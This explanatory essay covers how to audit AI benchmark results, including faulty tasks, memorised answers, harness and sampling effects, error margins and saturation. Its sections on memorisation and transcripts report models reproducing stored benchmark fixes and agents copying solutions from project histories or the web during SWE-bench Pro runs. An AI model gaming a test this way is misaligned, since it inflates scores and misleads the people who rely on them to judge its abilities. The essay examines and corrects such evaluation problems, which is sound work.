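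These figures also make the best score look suspicious. If 23% of the tasks were impossible to pass legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 77%, but one model scored 80.3%. Some of the tasks counted as broken are probably just very hard, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated name from the conventions of the surrounding code. But models could also have memorized the human fix or looked it up, and a score above 77% is a good reason to check for both.

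### Look for memorised answers

OpenAI used GPT-5 to question other models about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 received each task's description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details that GPT-5 hadn't given them. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not itself revealed the answer.

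All three models had memorised parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that another fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment from it word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone.

The examples OpenAI published prove that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not that their scores were much too high. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall, so nobody can tell from the examples which model gained most. A model may also recall a fix under persistent questioning and still solve the task by ordinary reasoning during the test.

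The evidence of an effect on scores is better for GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the project in question, had probably added this parameter around version 4.1. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but together they account for 6.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, slightly more than the previous six months of progress.

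A simpler method is to compare a model's scores on tasks it could have seen with its scores on tasks it could not have seen. FrontierMath allows this because OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has only part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions.

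| GPT-5.4 Pro | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Memorisation should raise the scores in the first column. Those scores are higher in Tiers 1–3 and lower in Tier 4, but neither difference is statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. However, only 53 solutions were held back in Tiers 1–3, so the comparison could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 15 points. It also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard.

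The reader should drop a benchmark if such a gap is larger than chance would explain and at least as large as the lead she wants to interpret. She should also drop it if a model recalls stored answers exactly, even in a small sample, unless she can compare the models on tasks that none of them has seen.

### Read the transcripts for shortcuts

Even a model that has memorised nothing can find the answer during the test. An agent working on old code may have access to the project's later history, including the fix it is supposed to write. The only reliable way to notice this is to read the transcripts, which record what the agent did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

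The code-editor company Cursor used an AI agent to search SWE-bench Pro transcripts for cases where a model had looked up the fix. According to the software company Hyrax's blog (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The first figure makes the problem look worse than the second does. If 63% of the successes came from retrieval, they contributed about 55 points to the score, but the model lost only 14 points without retrieval. It could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks anyway. Evaluators can therefore find a shortcut by reading transcripts, but they have to close it and run the test again to measure how much it raised the score.

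An evaluator who finds a shortcut in a benchmark and can't remove it should drop the benchmark. If she does remove it, she should rerun the models and compare only their new scores, since one model may have relied on the shortcut more than another.

### Recompute the scores and the ranking

The last step is to correct the suspect tasks or leave them out and see what changes. FrontierMath is a good example of a thorough correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

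Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" but doesn't break them down by type. Two earlier corrections, one to a faulty grader and the other to a problem's wording, suggest what they were like. The blogger abvx, in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, describes lost signs, off-by-one answers, and correct mathematics copied wrongly into the checking code. This is plausible, since any of these would ruin a problem and be hard to see, but the post gives no source.

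Scores rose for all the models, while the ranking stayed similar. The largest reported change is for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, from about 35% to 72.5%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by an AI consultancy, compiles these figures from secondary sources and attributes most of the rise to the corrections.

Chance or different test settings probably contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5's score, along with the corrections. Its earlier score of 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI then removed seven problems from the tier and corrected 12. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, and none of its 17 successes were among the removed problems, it would have solved 29 of 41, or 70.7%. The corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only in this most favourable case. Anyone who wants to isolate the effect of a correction should regrade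 the stored answers where possible, and otherwise rerun the models with the same settings.

The similar ranking suggests that the old version could still tell strong models from weak ones, but it doesn't settle the order at the top. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 first on the corrected Tiers 1–3 with 87%, but the leaderboard that Digital Applied cites has GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0%, each plus or minus about two points.

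A reader should drop the benchmark if leaving out the suspect tasks changes which model leads, or makes the lead too small to affect her decision. Leaving out tasks also makes the scores less precise. Removing 30% of them widens the confidence intervals by about 20%.

### Remove tasks without favouring a model

One objection to this last step is that an auditor who removes tasks after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking she likes, even if she acts honestly. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 500 tasks, including 50 that both fail. Suppose also that faulty tests cause 20 of the shared failures, 20 of A's other failures, and 20 of B's other failures.

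| | All 500 tasks | Faults removed after a review of A's failures | Faults removed after a review of both models' failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| B | 80.0% | 82.6% | 86.4% |

If the auditor reviews only A's failures, she removes 40 tasks and A moves ahead by more than four points. All 40 tasks were faulty, but A gains the lead because she never looked for the faults that had counted against B. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified would have had the same problem if the company had deleted the 82 faulty tasks, because it had selected them from o3's failures. Instead, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

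The best remedy is to write the exclusion rule before seeing any results. The rule should state what counts as a fault, how many reviewers must agree, and which tasks they will review. They should review at least the tasks that any model in the comparison failed and a random sample of the tasks that all of them passed. *FrontierMath Erdos*, a set of 68 problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026, has such a rule for memorisation. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says that testers can leave out any problem that someone solved before a model's training data ends, and compare all models on the rest.

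When the results are already public, as they often are, the reviewers should at least not know which model failed. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro came close to this. They formed an opinion of each task from the description, the tests and the human fix before they saw the pipeline's analysis or any model's attempt. But the filter had already used the models' attempts to choose which tasks the engineers reviewed, so the models' results still influenced the outcome.

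Correcting tasks is usually better than deleting them, because it preserves the mix of topics. But corrections can still change the gaps between models considerably, even when the auditor treats every model alike. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in Tier 4. It regraded the stored answers to the problem with a faulty grader, and it reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier on the problem with faulty wording. Only OpenAI's models gained from either correction. Two versions of GPT-5.2 gained from both, which raised their scores by about four percentage points on the 48-problem test.

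That isn't evidence of favouritism, because the faults may have hidden a real difference. The 10% cut-off saved money and could not affect the order of the leaders. But a reader who sees all the gains go to one company should be able to check that the rule was fair, so auditors should publish the scores before and after the change.

### Audits by competitors and by AI models

Many auditors have a stake in the result. OpenAI competes on both coding benchmarks it audited. A developer has a motive to discredit a test on which its rivals do well, and it can choose which benchmarks to audit and when to publish. Epoch AI doesn't sell models, but OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark.

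These audits are still useful, because outsiders can check much of the evidence. OpenAI gives the identifiers of several faulty tasks and shows the tests beside the descriptions, so any programmer can judge whether the complaint is fair. Some findings also count against the auditor. OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised solutions, and the score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell about as much as Claude's when Cursor blocked the shortcuts. A rival's audit deserves much less trust if it names no tasks and finds fault only with other companies' results.

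The second difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that audits increasingly depend on the same models that take the tests, because human experts have missed too much. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, for example, and still missed faults. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that he and his colleagues have repeatedly seen a model get a question right when the expert who wrote it was wrong.

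A model that reviews an answer key will tend to flag the items where its own answer differs. If some of those flags lead to mistaken corrections, the new key will favour that model. The model is also likely to miss errors that it shares with the question's author. abvx says that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped to find many of FrontierMath's errors, again without a source. If so, it would help to know how often the corrected answer matched GPT-5.5's.

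Human review limits this risk only if people also check tasks the model didn't select. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the agents did, which suggests that the agents weren't over-reporting faults. But the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the other 445 could contain faults that neither group was able to report.

An auditor can estimate how many faulty tasks a reviewing model missed by having people check a random sample of the tasks it didn't flag. If they check 40 and find no faults, the share of unflagged tasks that are faulty is probably below about 7%. The auditor can also plant errors in a copy of the benchmark and count how many the model catches. She should use reviewing models from more than one developer and require each flag to include evidence a person can verify, such as a counterexample or a correct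 program that the tests reject.

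## Running the models on equal terms and on enough tasks

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks can mislead if testers run the models under different conditions, or if it has too few tasks to tell the models apart. Testers can mostly solve the first problem by writing down the settings in advance. They can also work out beforehand the smallest difference the benchmark can detect, and sometimes find that it isn't worth running.

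### One benchmark, many settings

Even a simple multiple-choice test can be run in different ways. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, and found that each worded the instructions differently and that the default temperature ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried several wordings and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and runs with identical settings varied about as much. So wording probably matters little for current reasoning models on simple tests.

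The harness matters much more when the model has to act. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. For example, a model may succeed under one harness but fail under another because it can't search the code properly.

Open models are also harder to compare fairly because many companies host them and some do it badly. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites a chart from Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Much of that gap came from the hosting. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut answers off earlier than their advertised limits. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks before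 it replies, so gpt-oss did equally well at all three levels. These problems affected newer models most, and people want results for a new model straight away.

In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. In its regular evaluations, it almost always clears such errors before it publishes a score, and other testers should do the same. Tasks that never run cause a similar problem. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of technical difficulties. A model that solves 334 of those 477 scores 70%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

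Models also need the same number of attempts at each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE, an open coding model, ten times on each SWE-bench Verified task. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of the tasks (a measure called pass@5), but all five succeeded on only 15.5% (pass^5). A developer who compares its own pass@5 with a rival's single attempt could show an 18-point lead without having a better model.

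Testers can estimate these measures from any set of repeated runs. If a model succeeded in *c* of *m* runs on a task, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. With three successes in ten runs, the chance is 53% for two attempts, while the chance that both succeed is only 7%. The first number is relevant to a user who can recognise a good attempt and throw away the bad one. Someone who wants to leave the agent unsupervised should look at the second.

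### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model finished half the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

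In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the model had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

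OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways on games it had not published. The "Standard" harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The "Provider Adapter" uses the two OpenAI features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort, including these four (with costs rounded to the nearest $100):

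| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two commonly quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels because each is the best result for its harness. At maximum effort, the Adapter scores 98.6%. The difference hardly matters here, but choosing the best of several runs favours the side with more runs.

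Astra scored 62.7% when all the models got the same bare interface, and someone ranking models from several companies needs that score. It scored 99.9% with the memory features its maker built for it. Any developer can use those features, so the higher score matters more to a buyer who plans to build on OpenAI's interface.

Many people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent jump to 99.9% came from features that had already helped Sol in July.

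The higher figure also probably doesn't set Astra apart from its competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% with the Standard harness, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims the same model scored 99.95% with its software. A vendor's claim about its own product deserves some suspicion, but if it is roughly right, a good enough harness brings both models so close to the maximum score that the benchmark can't separate them.

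### A common harness or each model's best one

The case for a common harness is that any difference in scores must then come from the models or from chance. Epoch AI recommends a simple standard harness for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. However, a common harness can still suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning they have kept from earlier steps, so a harness that deletes this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage that real users may never encounter.

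For example, in a study of a different question, Bjarnason and colleagues ran two open models, DeepSWE and Devstral-2, under two harnesses. One was nano-agent, a minimal harness of their own, and the other was R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train DeepSWE.

| | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE | 31.4% | 34.4% |

The two models look equally good under R2E-Gym, but under nano-agent Devstral-2 solves twice as many tasks as the other model, a gap of 32 points. A tester who ran both models only under R2E-Gym would have treated them equally and still missed that gap.

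*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On one SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference almost twice as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores.

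This comparison undermines rankings less than it seems to. The six models had similar scores, so almost any change of conditions would look large beside the gaps between them. A harness that raised every model's score by ten points would also leave their order unchanged. Zhang and colleagues split the variation in scores into three parts: one due to the model, one due to the harness, and an "interaction", which is the extent to which a harness helps some models more than others. Only the interaction can reverse a ranking. Adding a single search tool to an otherwise identical set-up reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which shows that the interaction exists, but its usual size is much less certain.

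Changing the harness doesn't always change how models rank. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks with a shared harness, with each model's own harness and with an open-source one. The models ranked in the same order with all three, and the harness mainly affected how much results varied from run to run. A more elaborate harness may also add little. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far richer one.

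*Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers 274 general tasks and seven harnesses, helps to reconcile these findings. Of six models in its results, GPT-5.6 Sol came first under six of the harnesses, but four different models came second under those six. A model that is clearly ahead will probably stay ahead under any reasonable harness, while the order of close competitors may depend on which harness the tester chose.

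Where the scores are close, the safest course is to run each model under both a common harness and the one that suits it best, and to report both results. If the models rank in the same order under both, the choice of harness doesn't matter for that comparison. If the order changes, the buyer should go by the results from the harness she will use. The developer's own harness is not always the best one. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, ran 20 pairs of model and task under both a shared harness and the developer's own, and the shared harness did better in 11 of them.

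Evaluators should also put the same effort into finding good settings for each model, preferably on practice tasks that don't count towards the score. Unequal effort is a particular worry when a developer runs its rivals' models. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication. The score it gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The score for OpenAI's older model, Sol, on a cybersecurity benchmark doubled to 11.5%, but at a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few points of noise. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, so they aren't clear evidence of manipulation, but readers can't judge them unless OpenAI explains what it changed.

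### Plotting scores against cost

Cost per task is a better scale for comparing models than effort labels such as "high" and "max", which each company defines for itself. Testers can run each model at several effort levels and plot a curve of its score against the cost per task.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two models get these results:

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
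| $0.50 | 58% | 45% |
| $5 | 66% | 74% |

A leaderboard that listed only each model's best score would rank B first, which would mislead a company that can afford only 50 cents per task. If one model's curve were above the other's at every price, that model would be the better choice for any budget. Here the curves cross, so the better choice depends on how much the buyer can spend per task.

Very high scores can take a huge amount of computation. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on 400 puzzles from the first ARC-AGI benchmark with six samples per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 91.5% but used about 86 times as many tokens. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the second came from a better model.

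However, more reasoning does not always cost more. On the Standard harness, Astra cost almost twice as much with reasoning switched off as at maximum effort, probably because it wasted many more actions. The choice of harness can also affect running time. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tried three open-source harnesses on investment-banking tasks and found substantial differences in running time but only modest ones in quality. Testers therefore have to measure the cost and running time of each run rather than infer them from the model's price or the effort setting.

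### The margin of error on a difference

Once the conditions are fair, the remaining question is whether a gap in the scores could be due to chance. When a model either passes or fails each task, the standard error of its score simplifies to

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. The standard error then measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another.

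Suppose model A solves 80% of 500 tasks and model B solves 82%. The standard errors of these scores are 1.79 and 1.72 percentage points. If each model had run on a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.72²), or 2.48 points. The 95% margin of error would be 1.96 times as large, about 4.9 points, so B's two-point lead would be only weak evidence that it is better.

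But both models took the same tasks, and models tend to struggle with the same ones. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. The standard error of a paired difference takes this into account:

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual tasks. If it is 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.57 points and the margin to about 3.1. The tester needs no extra runs to get this improvement, as long as she has kept the result of every task.

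It is easier to see why by counting tasks. A correlation of 0.6 implies roughly these numbers:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 374 | 26 |
| A fails | 36 | 64 |

The models did equally well on 438 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which is better. Of the other 62, B won 36 and A won 26. A fair coin tossed 62 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

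With about 1,180 paired tasks, a measured two-point gap would just exceed the margin of error. Someone planning a test needs more tasks than that, because if B's true lead is two points, the measured lead will fall below two about half the time and the test will miss it. About 2,400 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the lead.

Readers of published results rarely know the correlation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. With this rule of thumb, the margin in this example would be 3.5 points, so the correlation of 0.6 was slightly optimistic.

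Comparing many models also increases the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. It applies the correction to every pair, so nobody can report only the favorable results.

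### Running each task more than once

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and part from the model, which may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation between runs for three open models on SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with two harnesses at two temperatures, and ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

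Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model give the same answer every time, did not solve the problem. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the task. A temperature of zero can also change what the tester is measuring. For example, DeepSWE's score under nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller likewise advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

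A better remedy is to run each task several times and average the results. Miller's formula for the number of tasks shows how much this helps:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, and the two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs of the same task, and *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of runs per task. ω² is the variance across tasks in the true difference between the models. More runs per task reduce the σ terms but not ω².

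In the 500-task example, suppose half of the variance in the difference comes from repeated runs. Running every task five times would reduce the margin from 3.1 points to 2.4, but no number of repeats could bring it below 2.2. Running 2,500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.4, so new tasks help more than repeats when the tester can get them. Wang found that variation between runs usually accounted for more than half of the variance, so repeats may help more than this example suggests. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 tasks, he estimates that combining pairing with averaging lowers the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between two and four.

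Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per model are typically enough to detect a two-point improvement, and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Their calculation covers only the variation between runs on these particular 500 tasks, so it doesn't contradict the need for 2,400 tasks. A buyer whose own tasks aren't in the benchmark also has to allow for how the results would vary with a different set of tasks.

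### Tasks that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong, so a second question about the same passage adds less information than a question about a new one. Five runs of the same task are related in the same way, and a tester who counts them as five tasks will make the results look far more precise than they are.

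Miller's correction adds up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more. For DROP, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test with 250 problems in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. On another reading test it added only 10%, so testers have to calculate the effect for each benchmark.

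Evaluations of language models may often understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those reported.

### Choosing tasks adaptively

Another way to save money is to skip questions whose results are predictable. An adaptive test starts with a question of medium difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the reply. It then picks the question expected to give the most information about a model of that ability, and repeats this until the estimate is precise enough. In item response theory, the information from a question is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. A question the model gets right 95% of the time gives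 about a fifth as much information as one it gets right half the time, if both separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

This works best for placing a new model on a broad scale and is less suitable for choosing between two close competitors. The difficulty estimates come from earlier models and may be wrong for a new one, for example if its training data contained some of the answers. If each model gets its own questions, the tester also loses much of the benefit of pairing. She can avoid that by giving both models the same questions of intermediate difficulty, but the scores then no longer represent performance on the whole domain.

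Wang is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that a small number of questions, however carefully chosen, can't give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. He also points to earlier studies in which item response theory didn't work well on language-model benchmarks.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that if *m* domains have nothing in common, estimating a model's success rate in all of them to within ε requires a number of tests proportional to *m*/ε². This holds even if the tester chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. Covering ten domains takes about ten times as many tests as covering one, and halving the error takes four times as many. If the domains overlap a lot, far fewer tests are enough, because one result provides evidence about several domains.

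### When there are only a few long tasks

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody can build 2,400 tasks that each take an expert several days. Terminal-Bench, for example, has fewer than 100 tasks. Defenders of small benchmarks can also argue that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of capability than success on an easy one, because a model can guess answers on a multiple-choice test but can't repair a complicated system by luck. If a model solved a famous open problem, that single result would be convincing.

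Wang accepts the example of the open problem but thinks it proves little about ordinary benchmarks. Solving an open problem is so informative because everyone expects failure, so most such tests would fail and the tester would learn almost nothing from them. Once models solve a fair share of the tasks, the usual statistics apply again. On 30 tasks, with success rates near 50%, Wang's rule of thumb gives a margin of error of about 18 points on the difference between two models. The true gap would have to be about 26 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

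A model's score on a long task can also vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Claude Opus had the same best score, so comparing only their best runs would have hidden how unreliable Qwen was.

Giving partial credit for each stage of a long task provides more information than a single pass or fail, but the stages belong to the same task, so the tester should treat them as a group. Testers can also study fewer tasks in more depth. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing of an agent and a model, and measured the quality of the result on a continuous scale. This approach can show quite precisely which pairing is better at that task, but it provides hardly any evidence about other tasks.

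A small test can still support several useful claims. One success, checked for shortcuts, shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes. A few failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, since the model might succeed on another run or with a better harness. A small test can also detect large differences between models. Suppose model A solves 18 of 30 tasks and model B solves nine, with 11 tasks solved only by A and two only by B. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

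Wu and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, a limited set of tests can't establish that it always follows a rule, such as adding any two numbers correctly, because all its errors might be in cases nobody tried. Real models probably seldom fail only on untested cases, but the result is a good reason to report a success rate with a margin of error instead of claiming general reliability.

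Even an inconclusive result can be enough for a decision. If B leads A by 10 points on 30 tasks with a margin of error of 18 points, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 8 points in A's favour to 28 in B's, so the tester can't say that B is better. But if B is cheaper and she could accept a loss of 8 points, she can reasonably choose it without running more tasks.

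## Designing a test that outlasts a model generation

When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. By September 2026, 14 months after the release, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the tier as saturated. Part of the rise came from Epoch AI correcting faulty problems, but even on the corrected set, scores rose from 72.5% for GPT-5.5 to 97.6% for Astra in about three months.

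People who spend months of experts' time on a test want it to stay useful for longer than that. Good design can help, but every method makes the test less precise, more expensive or less relevant to ordinary work.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and 14 properties that might affect how long they last, such as age, size and whether the test data are public. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, by its standard error. With *n* questions, this gives

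R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √*n*)

The saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The team replaced the *n* in the usual standard error with √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results.

If the top five models score between 86% and 90% on 400 questions, the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error, it would be 0.05, which counts as low.

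The study rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning they had an index of at least 0.7. When the team switched to the usual standard error, the benchmarks kept almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. So "nearly half" is imprecise and probably too high, though the order of the benchmarks is fairly reliable. The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. Five models that all score about 30% would get a high index, even though a better model could still score well above them.

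Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those from the past two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. When the team analysed the properties together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, and therefore the index, even if the scores stay the same.

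Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, but the experts may not be the reason. A team that can afford experts may also choose harder subjects or check its tasks more carefully. The sample also over-represents benchmarks that developers still use, so it may leave out expert-made tests that saturated quickly and disappeared. Researchers could get better evidence by having experts and non-experts write tasks for the same benchmark, then tracking how fast models solve each group's tasks.

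The study found no sign that keeping test data secret delays saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time.

Secrecy can also protect validity without making a test last longer. Models may saturate a secret test because they have mastered its tasks. On a leaked test, one model may be well ahead because it memorised more of the answers, and the index would then be low, as if the benchmark still worked.

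### A wide range of difficulty

If all the questions in a test are equally hard, they stop being informative at the same time. The table compares two invented tests with 500 questions each. All the questions in the narrow test are equally hard, and the best model at release solves half of them. The wide test has 100 questions at that level and 100 at each of four harder levels. The levels are two units apart, and one unit of progress raises a model's chance of solving a question from 50% to 73%. The table shows the standard error of the model's estimated ability in the same units, and lower is better.

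| Progress since release | Narrow test: score | Narrow test: standard error | Wide test: score | Wide test: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.09 | 13% | 0.16 |
| 2 units | 88% | 0.14 | 30% | 0.14 |
| 4 units | 98% | 0.34 | 50% | 0.14 |

At release, the wide test would need more than three times as many questions to match the narrow one's precision, because most of its questions are far too hard for the first models. After four units of progress, the wide test is more than twice as precise as the narrow one. The hardest tasks are also difficult to check until some model comes close to solving them, so faults can go unnoticed for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath.

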